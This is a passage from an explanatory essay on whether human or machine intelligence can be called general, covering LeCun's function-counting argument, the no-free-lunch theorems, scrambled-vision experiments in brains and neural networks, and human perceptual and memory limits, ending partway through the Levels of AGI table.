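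### The same count for machines

A large AI model does no better than a brain. If it has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, it has $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits and can compute at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ functions. This exponent is 1/200 of the brain's.

A system with $B$ bits can represent every yes-or-no function of $n$ on-off inputs only if $2^n$ is no larger than $B$, because it needs one bit to record the answer for each of the $2^n$ input patterns.

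| System | Bits | Most inputs for which it could cover every function | Largest square black-and-white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion 16-bit parameters | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 43 | 6 × 6 pixels |
| Brain with $10^{14}$ synapses of 32 bits | $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ | 51 | 7 × 7 pixels |
| One bit in every atom of the observable universe | $10^{80}$ | 265 | 16 × 16 pixels |

By this standard, a computer made of the whole observable universe would be too specialised to handle a black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels. The count therefore cannot show that humans in particular are narrow. It cannot even distinguish them from a thermostat, since the share of functions that either can compute is almost exactly zero.

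LeCun might not regard this as an objection. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he says that there "can never be a completely general intelligence". The count does show that no finite system can master every possible task. But Hassabis had already accepted a version of this, and people call many things "general" that cannot do every task. Engineers call a laptop a general-purpose computer because its owner can load a new program for a new job, although it too can compute only a negligible share of the functions of a million bits. If we applied LeCun's standard to laptops, we could no longer call them "general-purpose", and we would lose a useful distinction between laptops and pocket calculators.

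The count also relies on an odd standard for performing a task. An agent computes a function only if it gives the right answer for all $10^{301{,}030}$ patterns, but nobody sees more than a tiny fraction of them. A person who saw ten different images every second for 80 years would see about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$. Storing a yes or no for each would take $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ bits, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's figure for the brain. So the count doesn't rule out a brain that gives the right answer for every image its owner ever sees, whatever those answers are.

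That does not prove that a brain could learn all those answers, and remembering answers is easier than applying what one has learned to new cases. For example, a person who has learned to recognise cats can recognise one that nobody has pointed out before. LeCun and Goldfeder and colleagues use a different piece of mathematics to argue that this ability has limits.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

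David Wolpert published a no-free-lunch theorem about learning from examples in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A learner sees the right answers for some inputs and then predicts the answers for inputs it hasn't seen. Wolpert proved that every learner makes the same number of errors on the unseen inputs, on average, when all possible functions are given equal weight.

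A case with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. If each input is labeled Y or N, there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to guess the third. One learner, the copier, guesses that the third label matches the second. Another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite.

| True labels of the three inputs | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
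|---|---|---|
| Y Y Y | Y, right | N, wrong |
| Y Y N | Y, wrong | N, right |
| Y N Y | N, wrong | Y, right |
| Y N N | N, right | Y, wrong |
| N Y Y | Y, right | N, wrong |
| N Y N | Y, wrong | N, right |
| N N Y | N, wrong | Y, right |
| N N N | N, right | Y, wrong |

Both learners are right four times out of eight, and no other learner could do better or worse. The eight functions form four pairs, such as Y Y Y and Y Y N, whose members agree on the first two labels and differ on the third. A learner sees the same evidence for both members of a pair, so it makes the same guess and is right for exactly one of them. A learner that tosses a coin also averages one right guess per pair.

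The proof works for any number of inputs. Let $D$ be the labels a learner $A$ has seen, $F_D$ the set of all functions that agree with those labels, and $x$ any input it hasn't seen. Half of the functions in $F_D$ say yes for $x$ and half say no, so whatever $A$ guesses,

$$\frac{1}{|F_D|}\sum_{f \in F_D} P\big(A \text{ guesses } f(x)\big) = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result about search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Suppose several programs are looking for the highest point of an unknown landscape, and each can check the same limited number of places. If they never check the same place twice, they all do equally well on average over all possible landscapes, so a program that heads uphill does no better than one that heads downhill.

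The theorem's conclusion depends on giving all eight functions equal weight. Choosing one of them at random, with equal chances, is the same as tossing a fair coin for each label. The first two labels then contain no information about the third, so no learner can use them to predict it.

The tie can disappear when some functions are more likely than others. Suppose Y Y Y and N N N each occur 30% of the time, and the other six functions share the remaining 40% equally. The copier is then right about 73% of the time and the contrarian about 27%. The copier does better because it is built on the assumption that labels tend to repeat, which is true in this world.

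LeCun draws a slightly different conclusion from the theorems, telling Manyika that "there are only a small number of tasks that any learning system can learn ...". This is true when there are many unseen inputs, but an average of one half does not imply it by itself, since the copier is right about four of the eight functions. With 1,000 unseen inputs, a learner's results over all possible functions are like the results of 1,000 coin tosses, and it would get 600 or more right on fewer than one function in a billion. This holds for every learner, though different learners do well on different functions.

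So any agent that learns must start with assumptions that suit some worlds better than others. Hassabis and Chollet both accept this. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and use the theorems to reject every definition of generality that covers "literally anything computable" as infeasible, because no single algorithm is best for every problem. But a definition can cover every problem without requiring an agent to be the best at each one. An agent scores well on universal intelligence, for example, if its weighted average performance is high, and the weights are not uniform. The theorems rule out a general learner only if "general" means successful when all functions count equally, which is not what Hassabis or Legg and Hutter mean.

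### Whether the world favours simple patterns

If every learner needs assumptions, how general a learner can be depends on how narrow those assumptions have to be. At one extreme, each kind of task needs its own assumptions, and a learner suited to images would do badly with language. At the other, one broad assumption is enough for nearly every task in the real world.

Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and colleagues argued for something close to the second view in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). Functions chosen uniformly at random almost always have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no program much shorter than the full list of answers can produce them. They argued that real data sets are far simpler, and that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. In one experiment, they trained a network designed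 for images on tables of data unrelated to images, and derived mathematical guarantees that it would predict new cases better than chance. They also found that the language model GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences that came from simpler formulas. Even untrained language models, whose settings were random, were more likely to generate simple sequences.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that every subject needs its own learner, although they do not show that a preference for simplicity is enough for every subject. Goldfeder and colleagues, writing three years later, still hold that a learner succeeds by fitting its target problem, and they point out that even the newer "general" methods exploit strong structure in a family of tasks. But they accept what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that methods which scale with computing power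 tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. On their account, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. This argument for specialization is about where to spend effort, and it no longer depends on building in separate assumptions for each subject.

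LeCun also replies, more philosophically, that simplicity depends on the observer. He tells Manyika that any measure of complexity will class a tiny number of things as simple and almost everything else as random. He compares this to thermodynamics, where a physical system drifts from order to disorder because very few of its possible states count as organised. On this view, people might find the world orderly only because they notice the kinds of order their minds can handle and dismiss the rest as noise.

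The first half of this follows from counting programs. There are so few short programs that fewer than one function in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than its full list of answers, whichever reference machine one chooses. The observer matters less for LeCun's count, however, because changing the reference machine might shift a function's complexity by a few hundred bits, while the full list of answers for a million fibres is $10^{301{,}030}$ bits long. Nearly all of these functions are therefore random on every ordinary reference machine. No mind of any kind could predict their unseen answers, because nothing connects them to the answers it has seen.

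This considerably weakens the count as an argument about intelligence. Nobody thinks a gambler is less intelligent for failing to predict a fair roulette wheel, and almost all of the functions in LeCun's count are similarly unpredictable.

The observer matters much more for the small set of functions that do have short programs. As in the earlier two-environment example, two machines can rank two of these functions in opposite order of simplicity. An agreement among people to use one "Schelling point" machine would not settle which function is simpler, because other minds would have no reason to adopt that machine.

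Some patterns are also simple on any ordinary machine, yet no practical learner can find them. A short encryption program with a secret 256-bit key produces output that looks random to anyone without the key. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because the program and key fully describe it, but a learner would have to search through an impossible number of keys to predict the next symbol, and a preference for simplicity would not help. LeCun's case would be stronger if he left out the random functions and relied on tasks like this one, whose pattern a finite mind cannot discover in time. However, even these tasks defeat both people and machines.

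### Finite energy and infinite tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues give a second argument, which they present as another way of putting the no-free-lunch theorems. An agent that spends a finite amount of energy learning a finite set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. If total energy $E$ is divided evenly among $n$ tasks, each receives $E/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

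The division assumes that an agent has to spend effort on each task separately. Addition is a counterexample. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, but a child who learns the digits and the rule for carrying can add any of them. The child spends effort once to learn the rule, and then only on the sums that come up.

Most tasks have less in common than sums do. Suppose that an agent has 1,000 units of energy and that learning a task from scratch takes 10, so it can learn 100 tasks. If it first spends 400 units on something that all the tasks share, such as reading, and each task then takes only 1 unit, it can learn 600. This shared foundation saves energy only if the agent will face at least 45 tasks. In this example, a larger number of tasks is a reason to become more general, which is the opposite of what Goldfeder and colleagues conclude.

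But 600 is still finite. If learning each new task takes some minimum amount of energy, an agent with finite energy can learn only finitely many. Shared structure raises that limit without removing it. The limit disappears only if a single method covers an infinite family of tasks with no further learning, as with sums. The argument works best for random functions, which no agent could learn anyway. It is entirely correct about them because they have nothing in common, so knowing the answers to one doesn't help with another.

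Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. But it can also harm performance through "negative transfer", which occurs when tasks compete for a model's capacity or pull its parameters in conflicting directions. Many large models avoid some of this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this design as evidence that specialisation works better. They give a similar example from biology, where an organism with traits for many environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them. They also expect that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at either.

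That expectation is plausible, but it concerns which agent is best at a single task, and an agent can be broad without being best at anything. Q, in the first section, had the same middling score on all four tasks and lost to P at two of them. Someone who uses one of the models that route their queries gets the breadth of the whole system. The model achieves that breadth through specialised parts, just as a hospital does through its departments.

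A better argument for the same conclusion comes from the study of how long problems take to solve. In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, on the theory that any problem is solvable if one can state it as a search and check proposed solutions. LeCun tells Manyika they hadn't realised that the search is usually far too long. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, but with 20 cities there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$. Goldfeder and colleagues cite similar results showing that even restricted versions of planning are intractable in the worst case. They conclude that broad generality "has no reason to be computationally cheap".

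Here the tasks share plenty of structure, and one short program could solve them all given enough time. Shared structure therefore doesn't answer this argument, though it does answer the one about the division of energy. The argument is weaker in practice because real tasks are seldom worst cases and an approximate solution is often good enough. A delivery driver, for example, doesn't need to prove that no shorter route exists. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that planning is possible in practice, but they say that specialised agents are the ones that avoid the worst cases, by restricting the goals and environments they have to handle. How severe those restrictions must be depends on the particular tasks, and the general theorems about complexity don't settle it.

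### What a Turing machine can do with unlimited time

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules. Alan Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. A person with a pencil can also follow such rules, so a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation.

Hassabis has a point that counting unlearnable tasks does not capture. A chess program can only play chess, while a person can learn a procedure that nobody had thought of when that person was born. People have also extended their memories with writing and divided long computations among themselves, so they can do more than a single brain could do unaided. If generality means having no fixed list of tasks, humans seem to have it, and the size of the space of functions is irrelevant.

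His claim is even compatible with LeCun's count. Every one of the $2^{10^{301{,}030}}$ functions is computable, because a table of all its answers is a program that computes it. Given unlimited time, memory and data, a person could learn any of them by copying out the table. But the table would have $10^{301{,}030}$ entries, and there are not enough atoms in the universe to write it down. The disagreement about these functions is therefore only about how much time, memory and data the words "given enough" allow.

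Granting unlimited memory also makes Hassabis's condition too easy to meet. A brain has a finite number of states, so it is not a Turing machine without unlimited external memory, which the notebook provides. Hassabis's word "approximate" allows for this difference, but nearly any computer is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense. A home computer from the 1980s could run any program if someone kept supplying it with storage. If the ability to imitate a Turing machine made a system general, that computer would be as general as a human brain. Almost any programmable device meets Hassabis's condition and no device meets LeCun's, so neither condition helps to compare minds.

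Running a program is also different from learning one. A person who follows written rules for translating Chinese computes the translation, but someone else had to discover the rules. Hassabis wrote that a general system can *learn* anything computable. If learning means predicting from data, this is false even with unlimited time and memory. For any learner that is a computer program and always produces a prediction, we can define a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol is the opposite of what the learner predicts from the symbols before it. The sequence is computable, because we can generate it by running the learner and flipping each prediction, but the learner gets every symbol wrong. Shane Legg published a version of this argument in 2006.

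Such a sequence is designed to make one particular learner fail, and a different learner might predict it easily. It poses no problem in ordinary life, so Hassabis could make the weaker claim that people can learn an enormous range of computable things. That is probably what he meant, but the appeal to Turing machines doesn't support this weaker claim, so he needs evidence about what people actually learn.

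The concession of unlimited time matters most in practice. Suppose a person with pencil and paper can carry out one elementary step per second, and a computer a billion. The computer finishes a billion-step calculation in one second, while the person needs about 32 years without sleep. Both can do it in Hassabis's sense. In Majumdar's terms, a claim about what an agent can do must include a budget, and a great many computable tasks are beyond any person with a budget of one lifetime. To show that people are specialised in a sense that matters, LeCun would need tasks with a real pattern that a machine of modest size can learn and a person cannot learn in a lifetime.

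## How much do senses, wiring and memory limit what a human can learn?

LeCun has described a task that may qualify. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he imagined cutting a person's optic nerve and inserting a device that connects its million fibres to the brain in a random but fixed order, so that each point in the visual field always reaches the same wrong place. He was certain that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy. Neighbouring points in the world would reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where, he said, neurons connect only to others nearby.

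### A familiar world in the wrong order

The scrambled nerve is a much better argument than LeCun's count of mostly random functions, because the world behind it is as orderly as ever. The device throws nothing away, and anyone who knew its wiring could undo it. A million fibres have 1,000,000! possible orders, and specifying one of them takes

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!) \approx 18.5\ \text{million bits}.$$

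That is 2.3 megabytes, about the size of a digital photograph. By LeCun's estimate of its storage, the brain could hold about 170 million such orderings.

A learner would not need to be told the fibres' order. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar brightness, so fibres from neighbouring points tend to be active together, wherever the fibres end up. The learner could infer the order from this shared activity, much as an electrician could work out which houses share a cable by noting which ones lose power together.

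Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, tested this on 40,000 computer-generated black-and-white images of overlapping discs. Each image was 50 pixels square, and they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. They then measured how strongly each pair of pixels varied together, and used a standard mapping program to place strongly correlated pixels close to each other. The program recovered the original layout almost perfectly. The same layout also unscrambled photographs of faces, animals and landscapes, which had not been used to find it. 157 images were enough to recover a layout in which the distances between pixels had a correlation above 0.9 with the true distances.

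*Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (2026) describes a similar success with handwritten digits, even after the individual bits that encode each pixel were shuffled. However, Rahman and Nemenman's method can't determine whether the recovered picture is upside down or mirror-reversed. A learner would have to find that out some other way, such as by reaching for things.

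### What shuffled pixels do to a neural network

LeCun compared the wiring of the visual cortex to a convolution, the main operation in the image-recognition networks he pioneered. A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels wide, across an image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. This design builds in the priors that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Shuffling the pixels scatters those of an edge across the image, so no small filter can cover them.

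Several researchers have trained networks on images whose pixels were shuffled the same way in every image. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) and *URLOST* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. *Perceiver* (2021) and *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) used ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

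| Network | Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (Ivan) | CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% |
| Fully connected (Ivan) | CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Convolutional (Yun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 47.9% |
| URLOST (Yun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | | 86.4% |
| Convolutional (*Perceiver*) | ImageNet | 73.5% | 39.4% |
| Perceiver, learned positions (*Perceiver*) | ImageNet | 70.9% | 70.9% |
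| Transformer on patches (Nguyen and colleagues) | ImageNet | 82.8% | 57.6% |

The convolutional networks lose a lot of accuracy but stay far above chance. The most common mistake Ivan's network made was still confusing cats with dogs. The fully connected network links every pixel to every unit in the next layer, so it makes no false assumption about which pixels are neighbours. Even so, Ivan could not get past 62% on shuffled images by stacking more such layers.

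Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, assume less about images than convolutional networks do. They divide an image into pieces, usually patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and let every piece exchange information with every other. These patches still keep neighbouring pixels together. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped 40% of the pixel pairs before cutting an image into patches, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, but when they swapped nearly all of them, it fell by 25.

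Nguyen and colleagues then treated each pixel as a separate input and let the network learn the pixels' positions. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to such a network, because its design doesn't specify which positions are adjacent. The network correctly classified 86.4% of small ordinary photographs in 100 categories, compared with 83.7% for a network of the same size that used patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

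The Perceiver, a relative of the transformer, also takes in single pixels. With learned positions, it scored 70.9% whether or not the pixels were in order. The convolutional network in the same comparison lost 34 points when the pixels were out of order, even though each pixel came with a label giving its true position, which LeCun's device would not allow.

URLOST does better than any other network in the table on shuffled CIFAR-10 images because it first works out which pixels belong near each other. It measures how much each pixel reveals about every other, sorts the pixels into 64 clusters, and trains a transformer to fill in hidden clusters. When Yun and colleagues grouped the pixels at random instead, accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 55.7%.

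A machine can therefore learn to see through a scrambled nerve, at least with images much smaller than a million points, but it needs far more computation than with an unscrambled one. A transformer compares every piece of an image with every other. An image of 224 by 224 pixels requires about 38,000 comparisons when split into the standard 196 patches, but 2.5 billion when split into its 50,176 single pixels. A million fibres would require a trillion comparisons. URLOST also compares its inputs in pairs, and it slows down badly beyond about 10,000 of them. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the assumption about neighbours is a useful shortcut but isn't necessary.

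LeCun co-wrote URLOST, whose abstract calls dependence on a known layout "a limitation not found in biological intelligence systems". This is hard to reconcile with what he told Fridman. Yun and colleagues were thinking mainly of the retina, which samples the scene densely in the middle and sparsely at the edges. They point out that the brain still builds an orderly map of the retina, helped by waves of spontaneous activity that spread from each retinal cell to its neighbours. An infant with a scrambled optic nerve would receive those waves too, so the information needed to unscramble the fibres would reach the brain, but nobody knows whether the brain could use it.

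### What brains do with unusual input

No one seems to have scrambled an animal's optic nerve in this way. The closest experiments turn the visual field upside down, send it to another part of the brain or replace it with a different sense. All of them leave neighbouring points more or less next to each other.

In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and newts and rotated their eyes by 180 degrees. The fibres grew back to their original targets, so the animals saw everything upside down. When a fly was above a frog, the frog struck downwards, and it never learned to correct the error.

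People do much better. George Stratton wore an inverting lens for eight days in the 1890s and gradually learned to get around. In *The Myth of Upright Vision* (Linden and colleagues, 1999), four people wore inverting spectacles for six to ten days. All four quickly learned new connections between seeing and acting that let them reach and move correctly. But none reported that the world came to look upright, and brain scans showed no change in the map in their early visual cortex.

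Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) instead rerouted visual input in newborn ferrets, in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*. They operated so that fibres from the eye grew into the relay station for sound on one side of the brain, which passed the signals on to the auditory cortex. They trained the animals to give one response to a light and another to a sound, then showed them a light that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for light. They could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones through this pathway, though less sharply than through a normal one, and the auditory cortex had formed a map of the visual field. The auditory cortex can evidently do a fair part of the visual cortex's job if it receives visual input early enough.

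Human adults can also get spatial information through an unfamiliar sense. In *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection*, Bach-y-Rita and colleagues (1969) fitted a dentist's chair with 400 vibrating points that pressed a camera's picture onto the sitter's back. Blind people learned to recognise objects this way. Moving the camera themselves was important, and with practice they located the objects in front of them rather than on their skin. A later version used electrodes on the tongue. Sampaio, Maris and Bach-y-Rita (2001) found that untrained blind users had an average acuity of 20/860, meaning they had to be 20 feet away to make out what a normal eye can at 860. Nine hours of training doubled their average acuity. That is still very poor sight, but a few hundred points of stimulation can't carry as much detail as the million fibres of an optic nerve.

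Some people gain sight late. Held and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested five patients aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth, within two days of treatment. The patients studied a toy-like block by touch or by sight and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they used only touch and 92% when they used only sight, so they could see the shapes well enough. But when they had felt the block and had to choose it by sight, they scored 58%, close to guessing. Those who took the test again improved greatly within days.

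Other abilities don't catch up. Patients like these usually still have much blurrier vision than other people. In *Early visual experience and face processing*, Le Grand and colleagues (2001) studied people who had lost only their first two to six months of vision to cataracts. At least nine years later, they still had trouble telling apart faces that differed in the spacing of the features. This is better evidence for a limit on learning than a count of functions is, because years of ordinary practice had not removed the difficulty.

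Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of something that many animals can do and humans cannot "at a high level". The qualifier is needed because humans can learn to echolocate. In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman and colleagues (2021) trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people, aged 21 to 79, to click with their tongues and listen for echoes, in 20 sessions over ten weeks. The trainees improved at judging the size and orientation of objects and at finding their way through simulated corridors, and neither age nor sight seriously limited their progress. On some tests, a few of them did as well as people with years of experience.

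A bat still does far better, but much of its advantage comes from its ears and voice. Sound reflects poorly from objects much smaller than its wavelength. The highest pitch a young person can hear, about 20,000 cycles per second, has a wavelength of 1.7 centimetres in air. A bat call at 100,000 cycles per second has a wavelength of 3.4 millimetres, which is short enough to detect a moth. No amount of practice would let a person hear that call, although a detector that lowers its pitch can make it audible.

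### How much was there from the start

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think that neuroscientists have read too much into classic studies of brain plasticity. Researchers who map the cortex often assign each patch to the input that drives it most strongly. If that input disappears, an existing weaker input can become the strongest, so the map appears to change although the patch has not acquired a new function. Makin and Krakauer conclude that learning and injury strengthen capacities the tissue already had, and that the cortex cannot take on arbitrary new functions, even early in development.

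Their conclusion undermines the view that the brain is a uniform learning machine, but it affects the behavioural results less. Blind people did recognise objects through the skin of their backs, and their abilities are equally broad whether they used new circuits or old ones.

In *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most of what animals can do comes from evolution rather than from learning during their lifetimes. He points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Human infants can discriminate faces soon after birth, though they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador expects natural selection to restrict learning to what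 an animal needs to survive. He calls the tasks that people describe as general intelligence "decidedly specialized".

But the genome is far too small to contain a finished human brain. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, since $2^{37}$ is a little over 100 billion, so a complete list would take

$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}.$$

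The genome's three billion letters, at two bits each, could hold less than a five-hundred-thousandth of that list, so the genome must contain rules for growing connections instead. Zador suggests that this bottleneck favours generic rules that are more likely to work for many purposes. He notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, which may be why the ferrets' auditory cortex coped so well with visual input. Brains therefore start with a great deal of structure, but much of it may suit a wide range of tasks.

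"Connect to your neighbours" is a very short rule, and it works well when neighbouring parts of the cortex receive signals from neighbouring parts of the world. A scrambled nerve would make the rule useless, so LeCun's prediction seems likely to be right. But his premise is too strong. Many fibres run between distant areas of the brain, which might use them to compare far-apart signals as a transformer does, though less efficiently. LeCun predicted only that vision would be worse. A convolutional network with only small filters at the front still classified more than half of Ivan's shuffled images correctly, and a person with a scrambled nerve might likewise have poor vision rather than none.

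### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour is also slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that it runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. They count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that do not matter to the task. For example, a fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English text is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

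Their other examples try to get around the speed of the fingers. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds first. A cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, so he took in

$$\frac{65\ \text{bits}}{5.5\ \text{seconds}} \approx 11.8\ \text{bits per second}.$$

A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough figure. The senses supply far more than even 50. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve about 100 million.

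The estimate measures the size of the answer, not the difficulty of the question, so it doesn't prove that the mind is narrow. A radiologist who looks at a scan and says "tumour" or "no tumour" produces at most one bit, however much work the visual system did to reach that answer. A brain limited to 10 bits per second could in principle answer ten yes-or-no questions a second, of any difficulty. The limit applies to how quickly a person can act on what they know, and perhaps to how quickly they can take in something new.

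At the second of these rates, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day gets through about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or two gigabytes, in 80 years. If that is all anyone can absorb, nobody could memorise a longer random string, though a cheap memory card could store one. But few tasks that people care about are like random strings. The rules of chess and the laws of motion, for example, each fit on a page.

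Zheng and Meister consider the objection that brains unconsciously absorb far more than this. They reply that there is less to absorb than one would think. In one experiment they cite, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Even if the kittens' brains adjusted perfectly, they learned only that edges fall within a 40-degree range of angles instead of the full 180, which is about two bits of information. A brain does not have to learn such a pattern separately for each point in the visual field, because natural scenes have much the same statistics everywhere.

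A brain with a scrambled nerve could not use that shortcut, because it would have to discover a separate position for every fibre. At 10 bits per second, learning the 18.5 million bits would take about 32 waking days. If people could not do it, the obstacle would be their wiring, since even at this pessimistic rate the amount of information would not put the task out of reach.

### Why a cheap program beats Carlsen

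Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards. The best computers are far stronger, and it is not hard to write a program that beats him. They think people overrate him because human limits shape their idea of good chess.

The gap is fairly clearly due to limits on human speed and memory. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side means examining about $35^4$, or 1.5 million, sequences. Deep Blue checked some 200 million positions per second when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so it could do this in less than a hundredth of a second. A person who checked one position per second would need 17 days. People can also keep only a handful of separate items in mind at once, so they would lose track of the branches long before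 finishing.

Strong chess players compensate for limited memory by recognising patterns. In *Perception in Chess*, William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed people a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master replaced about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master had almost no advantage. Years of practice had taught the master to see familiar groups of pieces as single items, and so to remember more pieces without holding more items in memory.

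Kasparov lost that match by only 3½ to 2½, against a machine that searched perhaps a hundred million times faster than he did. His knowledge of which moves were worth considering made up for nearly all of the difference. This suggests that people learn the patterns of chess very well and fall short because they search slowly. Human memory and speed are still real limits, and chess programs have since pulled far ahead.

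Chess only partly meets the requirement for a telling example. A modest machine reaches a level that no person can reach in a lifetime, which is strong evidence that human intelligence is poorly suited to searching large trees of possibilities. But a child can learn to play a sensible game in a few weeks, so chess is evidence of how well humans can do something, and little evidence of how many kinds of thing they can do. The argument's "objective" standard is also just another comparison, because no one knows what perfect chess looks like. A later program may outplay today's best by as much as today's best outplays Carlsen.

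### Who gets the credit for a tool

The obvious reply to all of these limits is that people use tools. An infrared camera shifts invisible light into the visible range. Pencil and paper hold the intermediate steps of a long multiplication, and a chess program searches through possible moves. A second device containing a table of a million entries would easily defeat even LeCun's device.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argued in *The Extended Mind* that some tools are part of the user's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the other person's memory counts as part of the mind, the notebook should too, as long as Otto always has it with him and trusts what it says. Frederick Adams and Kenneth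 Aizawa objected that a tool can be closely connected to a thinking process without being part of it.

For measuring generality, it is more useful to ask what happens when someone else uses the tool than to ask where the mind ends, which we may not need to settle. If Carlsen plays with a top chess program at his side and a beginner then takes his place and accepts the program's moves, the results will hardly change, so the program deserves nearly all the credit. If a beginner takes over from an astronomer at a large telescope, the discoveries will probably stop, because the telescope supplies the light but its user has to know where to point it and what the image means. Notation is more like the telescope than the chess program, since a page of algebra is useless to someone who has not learned to read it.

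Inventing the tool is a separate achievement, and it is the one that impressed Hassabis when he pointed out that people had created chess. It belongs to humanity over many generations more than to any one person. Very few people could build a calculator from raw materials, so owning one doesn't show that a person could make it.

Majumdar's budget offers a practical solution by listing the outside tools an agent may use. A person, a person with a pencil and a person with a laptop then count as three different agents, with very different scores. The same rule has to apply to machines. It would be unfair to let a language model search the web and run programs while a person works from memory, or the other way round.

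### What more time would fix

These limits can be sorted by whether unlimited practice would remove them. No amount of practice will let a person see infrared light or hear a bat's highest calls unaided. But instruments can translate such signals into ones that people can perceive, and physicists have learned a great deal this way about things no one can sense. The translation loses detail when the substitute sense carries less information, as with the vibrating chair. Human senses therefore limit what people can sense directly much more than what they can learn about.

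In principle, more time helps with limited memory and speed, but every human task has a deadline because people die. Magnus Carlsen, for example, has only a few minutes for each chess move. With a deadline that short, a large enough difference in speed has the same effect as an inability to learn.

Only the limits on wiring seem to restrict learning itself. More time or better eyes would not have helped Sperry's frogs, and the cataract patients had years of practice with faces. Such limits exist, but the ones documented in humans are narrower than the argument against human generality needs. They mostly affect how finely people perceive, and they depend heavily on early experience. Failure to learn from the scrambled nerve would be a far more dramatic limit, because the pattern is simple enough for a small network to find. But LeCun's confidence about what a human brain would do with it comes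 from his reasoning about the cortex, not from an experiment.

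## If not every task counts, which tasks should?

Being bad at echolocation makes people less general only if echolocation is one of the tasks that count. Researchers who want a definition they can apply to real machines usually limit the scope to tasks people do. They still have to decide which of those tasks to include, how well a machine must do them and how to combine the scores.

### A grid of levels

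*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from the range of tasks it can perform. It places systems on a grid with five levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
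| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

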